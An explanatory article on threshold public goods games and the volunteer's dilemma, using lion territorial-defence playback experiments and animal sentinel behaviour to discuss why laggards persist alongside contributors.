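# Threshold public goods games and the division of labour between laggards and contributors

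## How a threshold public goods game works

A threshold public goods game is a mathematical model of collective action in which a group gets a shared benefit only if enough of its members contribute effort or resources to produce it. Economists and evolutionary biologists use the model for jobs that are too big for one or two individuals but do not need everybody. For example, five hunters may live together and need three people to surround a large animal. If only two go out, the animal escapes and they have wasted the day. If three go out, they kill it and all five eat. If all five go, nobody eats any better, and two of them have worked unnecessarily. The group therefore does best when two members stay at home, even though those two eat without having worked.

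A laggard is an individual with a strong tendency to hold back from a particular collective action. Researchers first used the word for lions that hung back when their pride heard intruders. Biologists disagree about why laggards persist, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few exact definitions.

*Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) lists many real tasks that resemble the five hunters' problem. Lions chase small prey alone, but about four to seven of them hunt large prey together, creeping up from different sides and cutting off the escape routes. A traditional whaling boat needs a minimum crew, and a strike needs enough strikers. Some bacteria secrete chemicals that are useful only when enough cells produce them.

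Few of these tasks have a perfectly sharp cut-off. The chance of success more plausibly rises along an S-shaped curve as more members contribute. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, argued that a single step approximates such curves well and is the more realistic choice for small groups. When Boza and Számadó replaced the step in their simulations with a fairly steep S-curve, the dynamics stayed the same, except when every member had to contribute. In that case, slightly changing the steepness had a large effect on the outcome.

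### Public goods and the ordinary game

Economists call a good public if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. A grain of rice has neither property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates the first property with a streetlight, which also shines on a neighbour who never paid for it, and the second with a symphony, which Bob can enjoy without taking anything from Sally.

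By that standard, meat is an awkward example, because what one hunter eats is no longer available to the others. It comes close to a public good only if there is more than the group can eat and nobody guards it. Some hunters do guard it. Alvard (2002), in *Carcass ownership and meat distribution by big-game cooperative hunters*, found that the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia divide each whale into privately owned shares, and that the right to a share depends mainly on having taken part as a hunter, a craftsman or a corporate member. The boats still need a crew, so there is a threshold, but someone who contributes nothing has no automatic claim on the whale. Defence of a shared territory fits the definition better, because keeping intruders out benefits every member of the pride or village.

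The ordinary, linear version of the game has no threshold. Each contributor pays a cost c and adds an amount r to a common pot, which all n members of the group split equally. A contributor gets back r/n from his own contribution, so if r/n is below c, he loses c − r/n by contributing, whatever the others do. For example, with n = 5, c = 0.3 and r = 1, each contribution gives every member 0.2 and costs the contributor 0.3. If all five contribute, each ends up with 0.7. If one member then stops, he gets 0.8 from the other four's contributions, and they drop to 0.5 each. Everyone has the same reason to stop, and if everyone does, everyone gets 0. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) includes this as the textbook case in which contribution always dies out.

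In this linear game, the group's average payoff is 0.14 times the number of contributors, so it is highest when all five members contribute, and each laggard lowers it. In a game with a threshold, a laggard does not always lower the average payoff.

### The payoffs with a threshold

In the threshold game, every member of a group of n receives a benefit b if at least k members each pay a cost c, and nobody receives it otherwise. Those who paid do not get their cost back if the attempt fails. The benefit b has to exceed c, or no one would ever gain by contributing. What a player earns depends on how many of the other n − 1 members contribute:

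| Other members who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for holding back | Gain from contributing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than k − 1 | −c | 0 | −c |
| Exactly k − 1 | b − c | 0 | b − c |
| k or more | b − c | b | −c |

The running example uses n = 5, k = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.3. If at most one other player contributes, a contributor loses 0.3. If exactly two others contribute, the player is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group meets the threshold, and contributing raises their payoff from 0 to 0.7. If three or four others contribute, contributing lowers the player's payoff from 1 to 0.7. In the linear game, contributing always lowers a player's own payoff, but here it raises that payoff only when the player is pivotal.

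The cost of contributing varies between models. Peña and colleagues review versions in which contributors split a fixed cost, and versions from economics in which they bear the cost only if the group succeeds. The fixed, non-refundable cost used here is the simplest, and the worst for a contributor whose group falls short.

The threshold k determines which of three families a game belongs to. If k = 1, the top row of the table disappears, because there cannot be fewer than zero other contributors. One contribution is enough to provide the good, and the only question is who will make it. This is the volunteer's dilemma. If k = n, the bottom row disappears. Nobody can ride free, because the good requires everyone to contribute, and the only danger is that somebody doesn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. When k lies between 1 and n, as in the standing example, all three rows remain, and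 a contribution can be wasted either because too few others contributed or because enough others did without it. De Jaegher calls this intermediate family a hybrid game when the cost is low enough for contributors to persist, and treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up not contributing, when the cost is too high.

### The best group

Suppose a group has m contributors. Together they pay cm, which comes to cm/n per member. If m is at least k, each of the n members also receives b, so the average payoff is b − cm/n. If m is less than k, nobody receives anything and the average is −cm/n. Adding one more contributor therefore always lowers the average by c/n, except at the single step from k − 1 to k, where the whole benefit arrives at once. The average peaks at m = k. In the standing example:

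| Contributors in the group | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each who holds back | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.7 | – | 0.70 |

A group with three contributors and two laggards has a higher average payoff (0.82) than a group of five contributors (0.70). The whole gain goes to the two laggards, since each contributor gets 0.7 in either group.

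A group with exactly three contributors is also stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. A contributor who quits drops from 0.7 to 0, and a laggard who joins drops from 1 to 0.7. The difficulty arises when groups form by chance and nobody assigns the roles. Let x be the share of contributors in a large population, and set x = 0.6, which is three in five. Although the population has the right proportion of contributors, only about 35% of groups of five drawn at random contain exactly three. About 32% have too few and fail, and about 34% have more than they need. The average payoff across the population is 0.50, well below the average of 0.82 in a group with exactly three contributors.

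### How the mixture changes over time

To ask which behaviour lasts, biologists let payoffs stand for reproductive success or, among people, for how readily others copy a way of behaving. The usual tool is the replicator dynamics, an equation that Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With only two strategies, the contributors' lead over the average is (1 − x) times their lead over those who hold back, so the equation becomes

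dx/dt = x(1 − x)(contributors' payoff − payoff of those who hold back).

In the linear game above, the difference in the last bracket is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 at every value of x. At x = 0.5, the share of contributors falls at a rate of 0.025, and it keeps falling until none are left. In the threshold game, the difference is b times the probability of being pivotal, minus c. That probability depends on x, so the difference can change sign as x changes, and a stable mixture of contributors and laggards can form.

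A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a few mutants who do something else. For two players, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) entry requires the established strategy to earn more against itself than any mutant earns against it. If the two tie, the established strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. In a population where everybody holds back, a lone contributor with k = 3 loses 0.3 and gets nothing, so holding back is stable. With k = 1, the lone contributor produces the good unaided and earns 0.7. His four groupmates earn 1, but nearly all the other groups earn 0, so contributing spreads. Peña and colleagues note that for games of this kind, the stable resting points of the replicator dynamics are the evolutionarily stable strategies, so either idea can be used.

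A mixture in the replicator equation can represent either a population of fixed types or a population of identical individuals who randomise. For example, half the people in one village might always hunt and half never do, while everyone in another village tosses a coin each morning to decide. The first village has a polymorphism, meaning a lasting mixture of types. On any one day, a party of five drawn at random from either village has a 31% chance of containing exactly three willing hunters, so an observer could not tell the villages apart. Over a month the observer could, because in the first village the same people stay at home every time. The difference also affects the group, since five neighbours with fixed habits can reliably have exactly three hunters every day, but five coin-tossers cannot.

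The equations of Peña and colleagues cover both fixed types and randomisers. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, warned against treating the two as equivalent. They worked through a series of models, ending with a small population of animals that either fight over a resource or give way, and found that natural selection discriminates between fixed types and randomisers in subtle ways.

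Multilevel selection acts between individuals and between groups at the same time. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* with three groups of three. In one kind of event, a member who doesn't contribute reproduces, and its offspring replaces a contributor in the same group. In the other, a group with two contributors copies itself, and the copy replaces a group with none. Events within groups reduce the number of contributors, in a game like the linear one, while events between groups increase it, and the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two. In their model, a group's average payoff determines its success against other groups.

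When groups compete on average payoff, a group with three contributors (0.82) beats one with five (0.70), which beats one with two (−0.12). Competition between groups therefore favours more contributors only up to the threshold of three. Cooney and colleagues find that a mixed group can also have the highest average payoff in games between pairs, if two contributors who meet produce much less than twice what one produces.

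West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that group selection is another way of doing the mathematics of kin selection rather than a separate mechanism. In kin selection, a gene spreads because its carriers help relatives who also carry it. If they are right, an explanation based on competition between groups can still be correct, but it should also be possible to express it in terms of benefits to relatives.

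### Two meanings of division of labour

In writing about laggards, "division of labour" can mean two things. Some members may do a job while others do not, like the three hunters and the two who stay at home. Or members may do different jobs, as when the two who stay at home guard the camp. Boza and Számadó modelled the second kind by letting individuals contribute to hunting, to defence against other groups, to both or to neither. Someone who looks like a laggard in the hunt may contribute just as much to defence.

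A split between individuals that contribute and individuals that do not can count as cooperation if it meets certain conditions. West and Cooper, in *Division of labour in microorganisms*, require that individuals do different things, that some of what they do helps others, and that the split benefits everyone involved once effects on relatives are counted. They accept the case of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, in which only some cells secrete the enzymes that break proteins down into food for the whole neighbourhood. They reject a case in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, even though a count of contributors would look much the same, because some lineages stop making the molecules that gather iron and live off those their neighbours make, which leaves the producers worse off.

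There are three competing views of laggards. The exploitation view treats them as free riders who benefit while others do the work, so the puzzle is why contributors tolerate them. On the balance view, selection between individuals is enough to produce a mixture of laggards and contributors, because an individual does better by holding back when contributors are plentiful and by contributing when they are a little too scarce, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Boza and Számadó proposed the group-advantage view, in which laggards keep their group from wasting effort, and groups with about the right number of them displace groups in which everyone contributes.

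## Laggards as free riders: the evidence from lions

The view that laggards exploit contributors rests largely on fieldwork with African lions in Tanzania. Female lions live in prides, groups of related adults that hold the same territory for generations. The territory supplies water, prey and places to hide cubs, and every female in the pride can use all of it, whether or not she helps defend it. Defence is dangerous, because rival lions wound and sometimes kill each other. Palmer, Borrego and Packer (2023) estimate in *Social Strategies of the African Lion* that potentially fatal encounters with other groups occur about every five days in the Serengeti. A female who lets her companions go first can still use the territory while avoiding much of the risk.

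### Playing roars to lions

Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer published the central experiment in *Science* in 1995. They played recordings of unfamiliar females' roars to eight prides, 6 to 15 times each over two years, and watched which lions went to investigate.

Jon Grinnell, a former student of Packer's, describes the research group's usual procedure in his review *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions* (Grinnell, 2002). The researchers hid a loudspeaker in vegetation 200 metres from the lions, 20 to 30 minutes before sunset, when lions often roar and there is still enough light to film. They played recorded roars from lions that lived more than 30 kilometres away or had died before the listeners were born. They usually waited at least a week before testing the same lion again, so that it would not get used to the sound.

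Heinsohn and Packer timed how long each female took to reach the midpoint, 100 metres from the speaker, measured the gaps between the females at that point, and counted how often each one glanced back. According to a summary on Daily Kos, they also noted the order of arrival and converted the results into standardised ranks. Some females consistently led, and others consistently lagged.

Heinsohn and Packer also varied the odds by playing the roars of either one or three intruders. Of the 12 laggards they identified, six were "unconditional laggards", which lagged to the same degree whatever the odds. Three "conditional cooperators" lagged least when their help would make the most difference. The other three, the "conditional laggards", fell furthest behind when their companions most needed them.

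Some of these strategies fit the idea of free riding better than others. The conditional cooperators behaved rather like players in the threshold game who contribute only when they are likely to be pivotal. The conditional laggards abandoned their companions when the danger was greatest, which is easier to explain as avoiding injury than as saving effort that the group did not need. There were only 12 laggards, so the proportions are weak evidence about lions in general.

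### Leaders who recognised laggards

When the researchers came across a known leader with a single companion, they played the roar of one unfamiliar female. They managed to test six leaders both with another leader and with a laggard. Grinnell reprints the times for each pair, which average out as follows:

| Average across six leaders | With another leader | With a laggard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's time to reach the midpoint | 110 seconds | 192 seconds |
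| Companion's delay behind the leader | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Leader's glances back | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The sample was only six pairs, but all six leaders were slower, got further ahead and looked back more when they were with a laggard.

Heinsohn and Packer concluded that leaders recognise particular companions as unreliable, which requires a lion to remember how another lion behaved earlier. A simpler possibility is that the leader notices her companion dropping behind and slows down, without remembering anything. The averages fit either explanation, although Grinnell and, two decades later, Palmer and colleagues both favour memory.

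The leaders still approached, and reached the midpoint 48 to 106 seconds before the laggards. Near a real intruder, they would have been alone for that long. None of them refused to approach without her companion, though theories of reciprocity predict such refusals as punishment. Heinsohn and Packer wrote that leaders "provide an opportunity for laggards to gain a free ride".

### Lions that stayed out of the hunt

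Packer had already found something similar in hunting. In *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, Scheel and Packer (1991) measured what each lion did during 64 communal hunts of four prey species. They distinguished three strategies: refraining lions took no part, conforming lions hunted actively in groups whose members all behaved alike, and pursuing lions hunted actively in groups whose members behaved differently from one another. They assigned lions to strategies using finite mixture models, which treat observations as a mix of distinct types and estimate the probability that each observation belongs to each type.

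Males refrained from hunting more often than females and pursued less. Lions of both sexes were more likely to refrain when the prey was warthog, which is fairly easy to catch, and less likely when it was zebra or buffalo. Scheel and Packer compared several explanations and judged that refraining was cheating. Packer later told Sridhar (2021), in *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990*, that the question was whether a lion would make the effort itself or wait and eat a companion's kill.

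The threshold game suggests that lions that refrain from hunting warthogs may not be exploiting the others. If one lion can usually catch the animal, k is close to 1 and a second or third hunter mostly wastes effort, so a group in which some lions refrain is hunting efficiently. However, a warthog is small, so a lion that eats without hunting leaves less meat for the one that caught it. The case for exploitation is therefore stronger for hunting than for territory, where sharing with a laggard deprives the leader of much less.

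How often lions refrain from joining a hunt depends on local conditions. In Etosha National Park in Namibia, lions chase small, fast antelope across open ground with little cover. Palmer and colleagues report that lone hunters there succeeded 2.3% of the time and cooperating hunters 73%. They also report that the biologist Philip Stander, who studied these lions, recorded no cheating. A lion that stayed behind would usually have gone hungry along with the rest. Packer pointed out to Sridhar that the Etosha work followed only one group, of six females, and that Serengeti lions never cooperate to catch Thomson's gazelles, which are about the same size as Etosha's springbok.

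### Why leaders put up with it

Kin selection cannot explain why one lioness leads and another lags. All the females in a pride are closely related, so a leader loses less when a sister exploits her than when a stranger does. But the two are equally related to each other, so the laggard has as much reason to help the leader as the leader has to help her.

Reciprocity would require laggards to repay leaders, or leaders to stop helping laggards that don't. The researchers saw neither in territorial defence, but they found a hint that leaders expected something from laggards. Three of the 12 laggards were tested in pairs that heard recordings of three intruders, and all three pairs approached. When Karen McComb and colleagues played recordings of three intruders to three lone females, two of the females stayed still or retreated. A leader may therefore benefit from a laggard's company, although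 three pairs are too few to settle this.

Leaders might also gain private benefits, such as better food or more cubs. But female lions have no dominance hierarchy that would give leaders these benefits, and Grinnell reports that females have equal access to the whole territory and that males show no preference for particular females. Packer, Pusey and Eberly (2001), in *Egalitarianism in female African lions*, found that companions in a pride consistently raise similar numbers of surviving offspring.

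Heinsohn and Packer found no relationship between body size and leading, which counts against the idea that leaders are better fighters and so risk less by going first. They also found that females settle into leading or lagging by about eight months of age, well before they reach adult size at two or three years, and keep to it. This looks more like a polymorphism than a population of randomisers, although half of the laggards adjusted their behaviour to the odds.

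Grinnell favours mutualism as the explanation, in which cooperating is an individual's best option whatever its companions do. A pride grows only by raising its own daughters, so a female who lets a companion die weakens her own side for years. This gives a leader good reason to advance even with an unreliable partner, but it doesn't explain the laggards, because nobody would lag if cooperating were always the best option. Grinnell accepts this, and concludes that all females gain from defending the territory together while some take an extra short-term gain at the leaders' expense.

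### Male lions and later work

Male lions allow a better test of kinship, because they form lifelong groups, called coalitions, that sometimes include unrelated animals. Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995), in *Cooperation in male lions*, played the roars of strange males to 15 coalitions that were living with prides. Whenever two or more males were present, they approached. Lone males that heard three intruders failed to approach in three of eight trials. Neither kinship nor a companion's behaviour made a difference.

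The stakes are higher for males. In the long-term records that Grinnell presents, 1 of 29 single males took up residence with a pride, compared with 13 of 26 pairs and 16 of 20 coalitions of four or more. Residence usually lasts two or three years and may be a male's only chance to breed, so losing a partner in a fight could end it. Under these conditions, mutualism should remove any temptation to hold back.

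Some males lagged anyway, and five of the eight coalitions that the researchers tested more than once contained a consistent laggard. The odds did not affect how far these males fell behind, but they lagged more in thick cover, where their partners could not easily see them. Their partners did not look back any more often in thick cover, which Grinnell takes as a sign that they trusted the laggards to help if it came to a fight. Palmer and colleagues write that male lions very rarely defect, which fits the playback results only if walking some way behind a partner does not count as defecting.

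Later research on females has not overturned the original pattern, but has found that the value of the territory also matters. In Ngorongoro Crater, where lions live at high density and compete hard for land, Heinsohn found in 1997 that females seemed more willing to approach when outnumbered than Serengeti females, but they were still more cautious than Serengeti males.

### The limits of a recorded roar

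Playbacks let researchers choose how many intruders the lions hear and repeat the test on the same animals, which they could not do with chance encounters. The evidence for lasting individual differences is therefore fairly strong. But the lions never meet an intruder, so researchers cannot tell whether a laggard who arrives a minute late would then have fought. Researchers rarely see real encounters, but in those they have seen between male coalitions, the larger side always won. This suggests that males at the back help their side, if only because rivals can see them.

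A playback also tests only one task. A female who hangs back from intruders might hunt more than her share or spend more time guarding cubs, and the experiment would not show it. Grinnell looked for such specialisation and found little. Hunting records gave no evidence that female laggards took leading roles in group hunts. All five male laggards that he and his colleagues identified joined in roaring choruses, which advertise that a territory is occupied, and four had started one. He did not think this compensated for their lagging, but he did not think the data were good enough to rule specialisation out.

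### Wilson's reading

David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist who has long defended group selection, thinks that Heinsohn and Packer found group selection in the wild without recognising it. In an essay from ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), he compares their description of leaders and laggards with a passage by Charles Darwin, who argued that a high standard of morality gives an individual little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but gives a tribe with many moral members an immense advantage over other tribes. Wilson argues that Heinsohn and Packer failed to find a reward for leaders inside the pride because the reward comes from competition between prides.

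The running example shows how this could work. In a pride of five with the three leaders it needs to hold its territory, the laggards do better than the leaders. But that pride's average payoff is 0.82, compared with −0.12 for a pride with only two leaders. Groups of young females leave to found new prides in neighbouring territory, so a successful pride can multiply. Leading could then spread through the population even though leaders do worse than the laggards in their own pride.

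Wilson expects readers to object that this is only kin selection. He replies that relatedness explains why leaders cluster in some prides and laggards in others, but that laggards still have the advantage within each pride. West and Griffin would probably see no disagreement, since they regard kin selection and group selection as mathematically equivalent.

The lion data support only parts of Wilson's argument. Large prides do beat small ones, and females with better territories raise more cubs. However, a large pride does not necessarily have a high proportion of leaders, and Wilson gives no figures comparing prides with many leaders to prides with few. It is also unclear whether leaders reproduce less than laggards in the same pride, as his argument requires. Leaders take more risk, but if pridemates raise similar numbers of surviving offspring, there is little sign that laggards out-reproduce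 them. Wilson himself allows that someone may yet find that leaders have an advantage within the pride.

He says that the laggards seem to be cheating and getting away with it, and he gives the leaders all the credit for a pride's success. Boza and Számadó, however, hold that a group can do better with some laggards than with none.

Heinsohn and Packer also noted that a pride with too few leaders loses its territory. When a pride has exactly as many leaders as it needs, each leader is pivotal, so she does better by leading than by lagging, even though the laggards do better than she does.

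## The volunteer's dilemma: one contributor is enough

Heinsohn and Packer found no reward to explain why some lionesses lead while others lag. The balance view can explain the difference without one, provided the job is worth doing even for an individual who does it alone and shares the result. The simplest case is a job that needs only one contributor, such as calling out when a hawk approaches. The first call saves the flock, so a second adds nothing.

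The threshold game with k = 1 comes from sociology, where Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a group in which one member's action provides the good for everybody. Neither volunteering nor holding back is always the better choice. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, illustrates the game with prisoners who each face ten years in jail unless at least one of them confesses. Anyone who confesses serves one year and the rest go free, so every prisoner wants someone to confess but would prefer it to be somebody else.

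Diekmann connected the game to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

### How often each player volunteers

Suppose the players cannot agree on who will act, and each holds back with the same probability, q. Four steps give the value of q at which no player gains by changing strategy.

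1. A volunteer earns b − c for certain.
2. A player who holds back earns b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The average payoff for holding back is therefore b(1 − q^(n−1)).
3. If one choice paid better, players would shift towards it, so in a lasting mixture the two payoffs are equal. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
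4. The good fails only if all n players hold back. The probability of that is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Game theorists call this state a mixed equilibrium. With n = 5, b = 1 and c = 0.3, each player volunteers 26% of the time. Nobody volunteers in 22% of groups, exactly one member does in 39%, and two or more do in the remaining 39%.

The failure rates for groups of two, ten and fifty in this table are Archetti's, and the other figures follow from the same formulas:

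| Group size | Chance that each member volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 1.30 | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.25 | 26% |
| 50 | 2% | 1.21 | 29% |

Each member of a larger group volunteers less often. More surprisingly, the group as a whole fails more often, despite having more potential volunteers. By step 3, volunteering is worthwhile only if there is a 30% chance that the other n − 1 members all hold back, whatever the group's size. The group fails when the remaining member holds back too. In a pair, each member holds back 30% of the time, so the pair fails 9% of the time. In a group of fifty, each member almost always holds back, so the failure rate is close to 30%. It can never exceed c/b.

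The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good. *Let George Do It* presents Diekmann's game as a simple model of the tension behind that claim: one act can serve a group of any size, but a larger group gives each member more people to leave it to. In the game, these two effects cancel exactly for the individual, whose average payoff is 0.70 in a group of any size. When a shared reward is added, as in the model of *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), volunteering depends on the group's history as well as its size, and is highest when the group first grows and then shrinks.

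### What the mixture costs the group

A group of five with exactly one volunteer earns an average of 0.94 per member, because four members earn 1 and one earns 0.7. The random mixture averages 0.70. Of the 0.24 shortfall, 0.22 comes from groups in which nobody volunteers and about 0.02 from surplus volunteers.

A group in which all five members volunteer every time also averages 0.70. The laggards in the random mixture therefore don't benefit the group on average, because the losses when everyone lags cancel the effort they save. The balance view can explain why laggards persist, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from them. Diekmann made the same point about individuals, who do no better at the mixed equilibrium than by always volunteering, which is the safe choice.

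He also considered superrationality, the idea that players who know they all reason alike should adopt the rule that is best if everyone follows it. In the running example, that rule is to volunteer about half the time, which cuts the failure rate to 3% and raises the average payoff to 0.82. But the rule isn't stable, because if the other four players follow it, somebody volunteers 94% of the time. A player who never volunteers then averages 0.94, while one who volunteers gets 0.7.

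### Why the population always reaches the mixture

The same formula describes a large population in which a share x are born volunteers and the rest are born laggards, sorted at random into groups of n. A volunteer is pivotal when all n − 1 groupmates are laggards, which has probability (1 − x)^(n−1). The gain from volunteering is therefore b(1 − x)^(n−1) − c.

This gain falls steadily as volunteers become more common, from close to b − c, or 0.7, when they are very rare to close to −c, or −0.3, when nearly everyone volunteers. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, at x = 0.26 in a group of five. Volunteers spread below that point (the gain is 0.36 at x = 0.1) and decline above it (the gain is −0.24 at x = 0.5), so a population that starts with any mixture of the two types ends up at 26% volunteers. A population of only one type stays as it is until the other type appears, then moves to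 the same mixture. This outcome is not guaranteed in games that need several contributors, because the first few lose what they contribute.

In *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, Archetti argues that cheaters invade but then stop spreading. The question therefore changes from why cheaters do not invade to how a group can make sure that somebody acts.

For groups that stay together, it matters whether the mixture consists of fixed types or randomisers. If everyone randomises, each group goes without the good on 22% of days. If the types are fixed, 22% of groups never get it, and the rest get it every day. A laggard in a group without the good would gain 0.7 by contributing, so fixed types should be hard to maintain in lasting groups whose members can observe each other and adjust.

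### Relatives and the best group size

Family members have a further reason to volunteer. When nobody else acts, a volunteer secures b for itself and b for each of its n − 1 groupmates. Biologists weight the groupmates' gain by the average relatedness r, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. The pivotal act is then worth b[1 + r(n − 1)] rather than b, and the chance of holding back becomes

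q = (c / (b[1 + r(n − 1)]))^(1/(n−1)).

In other words, relatedness divides c/b by 1 + r(n − 1). For five half-siblings, that factor is 2, and the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 22% to 9%. The effect grows with group size, if r stays the same:

| Group size | Good fails, unrelated | Good fails, half-siblings | Average payoff, half-siblings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 6% | 0.71 |
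| 5 | 22% | 9% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 26% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 29% | 2% | 0.96 |

Among half-siblings, failure peaks in groups of four and then declines, so very large families would do best. This rarely happens in real families, because relatedness usually falls as a group takes in more distant kin.

Archetti's model favours an intermediate group size because it assumes that the damage from failure shrinks as the group grows, as it might if a predator takes only one victim. If b is 0.95^n, each additional member reduces the damage by 5%. For full siblings with c = 0.3, the failure rate then rises from 5% in pairs to 8% in groups of four, dips to 7% at about fifteen, and climbs to 15% at fifty, so pairs still do better than groups of fifteen. With c = 0.6, groups of about sixteen do best, failing 14% of the time against 20% for pairs. Whether an intermediate size is best therefore depends on the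 cost of volunteering.

Even where such a size exists, Archetti expected groups to outgrow it unless residents kept newcomers out, because individuals still gain by joining. This incentive to join comes from relatedness. When b is fixed and the players are unrelated, they earn 0.70 at every group size, so they have no reason to prefer a larger group.

Relatedness also allows volunteers to persist when the cost c is higher than their own benefit b. Unrelated players volunteer only if c is below b, but relatives need only c below b[1 + r(n − 1)]. Archetti applies this to the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When its cells starve, they gather, and some die forming a stalk while the others become spores on top of it. No cell would join the stalk if the others were unrelated to it. The comparison is loose, since a stalk takes many cells rather than one volunteer.

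Archetti also proposed getting more volunteers by making failure worse. If each member loses 2 instead of 1 when nobody acts, c/b falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and a group of five fails 9% of the time instead of 22%. The average payoff stays the same, because the rarer failures offset the greater damage and the extra volunteering. Archetti calls this brinkmanship and suggests that natural selection could favour it. But in his own equations, brinkmanship raises average payoffs only when the job needs more than one contributor, so selection would not favour it when k = 1.

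### Designated volunteers and taking turns

Groups that can coordinate earn much more than 0.70 on average. Suppose five neighbours know that one member will always volunteer. She earns 0.7 and the others earn 1, and nobody gains by switching alone, just as in a group with exactly three contributors when k = 3. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) counts n such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and notes that players usually cannot reach them without coordination.

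A designated volunteer earns 0.7, the same as under random volunteering, while each of the other members earns 0.3 more. If the members take turns instead, each volunteers one day in five and averages 0.94. The group's total payoff is the same whether the volunteer is fixed or rotates. Only a fixed volunteer creates a lasting division of labour, because members who take turns all do the same work over time.

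As with the three hunters in five, having the right proportion of born volunteers would not be enough. If one individual in five always volunteered, only 41% of randomly formed groups of five would contain exactly one volunteer. The group needs a rule that all its members can follow, such as "the eldest keeps watch". Every member can carry the same rule and behave differently according to age, so natural selection has no disadvantaged type to remove. The members also have to know one another, agree on who is eldest, and resist bargaining, since everybody would prefer somebody else to volunteer.

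Differences in cost can supply the rule for who volunteers, because the member with the lowest cost is the obvious choice. In the mixed equilibrium, however, members with higher costs are more likely to volunteer. Each player's probability of holding back has to make the others indifferent, so it depends on the others' costs. If one member of a pair has a cost of 0.2 and the other 0.3, the first volunteers 70% of the time and the second 80%. Diekmann gives the example of three bystanders watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim. At the mixed equilibrium, the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in. He thought it far more realistic that everyone would expect the swimmer to do it, and the students he tested in pairs mostly behaved that way.

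The member with the lowest cost of volunteering does not always become the volunteer, though. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace let players revise their choices over time, usually but not always switching to the choice with the highest payoff. The group then moves between equilibria, and in the long run a member with a relatively high cost may become the regular volunteer.

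Archetti doubted that low costs could evolve for this purpose, since a mutant with a low cost will always do the work and earn less than its groupmates. But earning less than groupmates would stop the trait from spreading only if they were the mutant's main rivals. In a large population at the mixed equilibrium, a rare individual with a cost of 0.1 earns 0.9 by always volunteering, against a population average of 0.7, so the trait should spread.

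### Sentinels

In many birds and mammals, one member of a foraging group watches for predators from a high perch while the rest feed. A second lookout adds little, so the threshold is close to k = 1. Archetti treats sentinel behaviour as the coordinated equilibrium rather than the random one. His best example is the Florida scrub jay, which lives in family groups whose members take turns watching, with little overlap. Non-breeding helpers do much of the watching.

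Other species show a similar but looser pattern. *Calling by Concluding Sentinels* (Hollén, Bell and colleagues, 2011) describes babblers, scrub jays and meerkats as usually having one sentinel at a time, with different individuals coming and going. The researchers know of only one species, the dwarf mongoose, with a strict rotation in which each animal relieves a particular companion. Some pied babblers call as they leave their post, possibly to request a replacement, but the next sentinel took over after an average of 3.2 minutes whether or not the departing bird had called.

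Walker, York and Young (2016) watched 25 groups of white-browed sparrow weavers in the Kalahari and never saw two birds on watch at once (*Sexually selected sentinels?*). This is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, because a sentinel was present only 21% of the time, so chance alone would have produced few overlaps. *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing* lists the species among those in which observers have seen several sentinels at once. *Testing for sentinel coordination in Smooth-billed Anis (Crotophaga ani)* reports that most ani groups had a sentinel for less of the time than coordination would produce.

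Where animals do take turns, they may not need to agree on anything. Watching mainly takes time away from feeding, which matters less to an animal that has just eaten. In simulations by Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026, *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*), a well-fed animal keeps watch until its energy runs down, and then a better-fed companion takes over. Turn-taking results from each animal following its own interest, but only where there is a vantage point that is hard to reach and easy to stay on. In an open field, every animal does a little of the watching instead. Turn-taking survives because animals respond to one another. The researchers also found that if genes fixed each animal's vigilance, mutants that watched less could always invade a group with dedicated sentinels.

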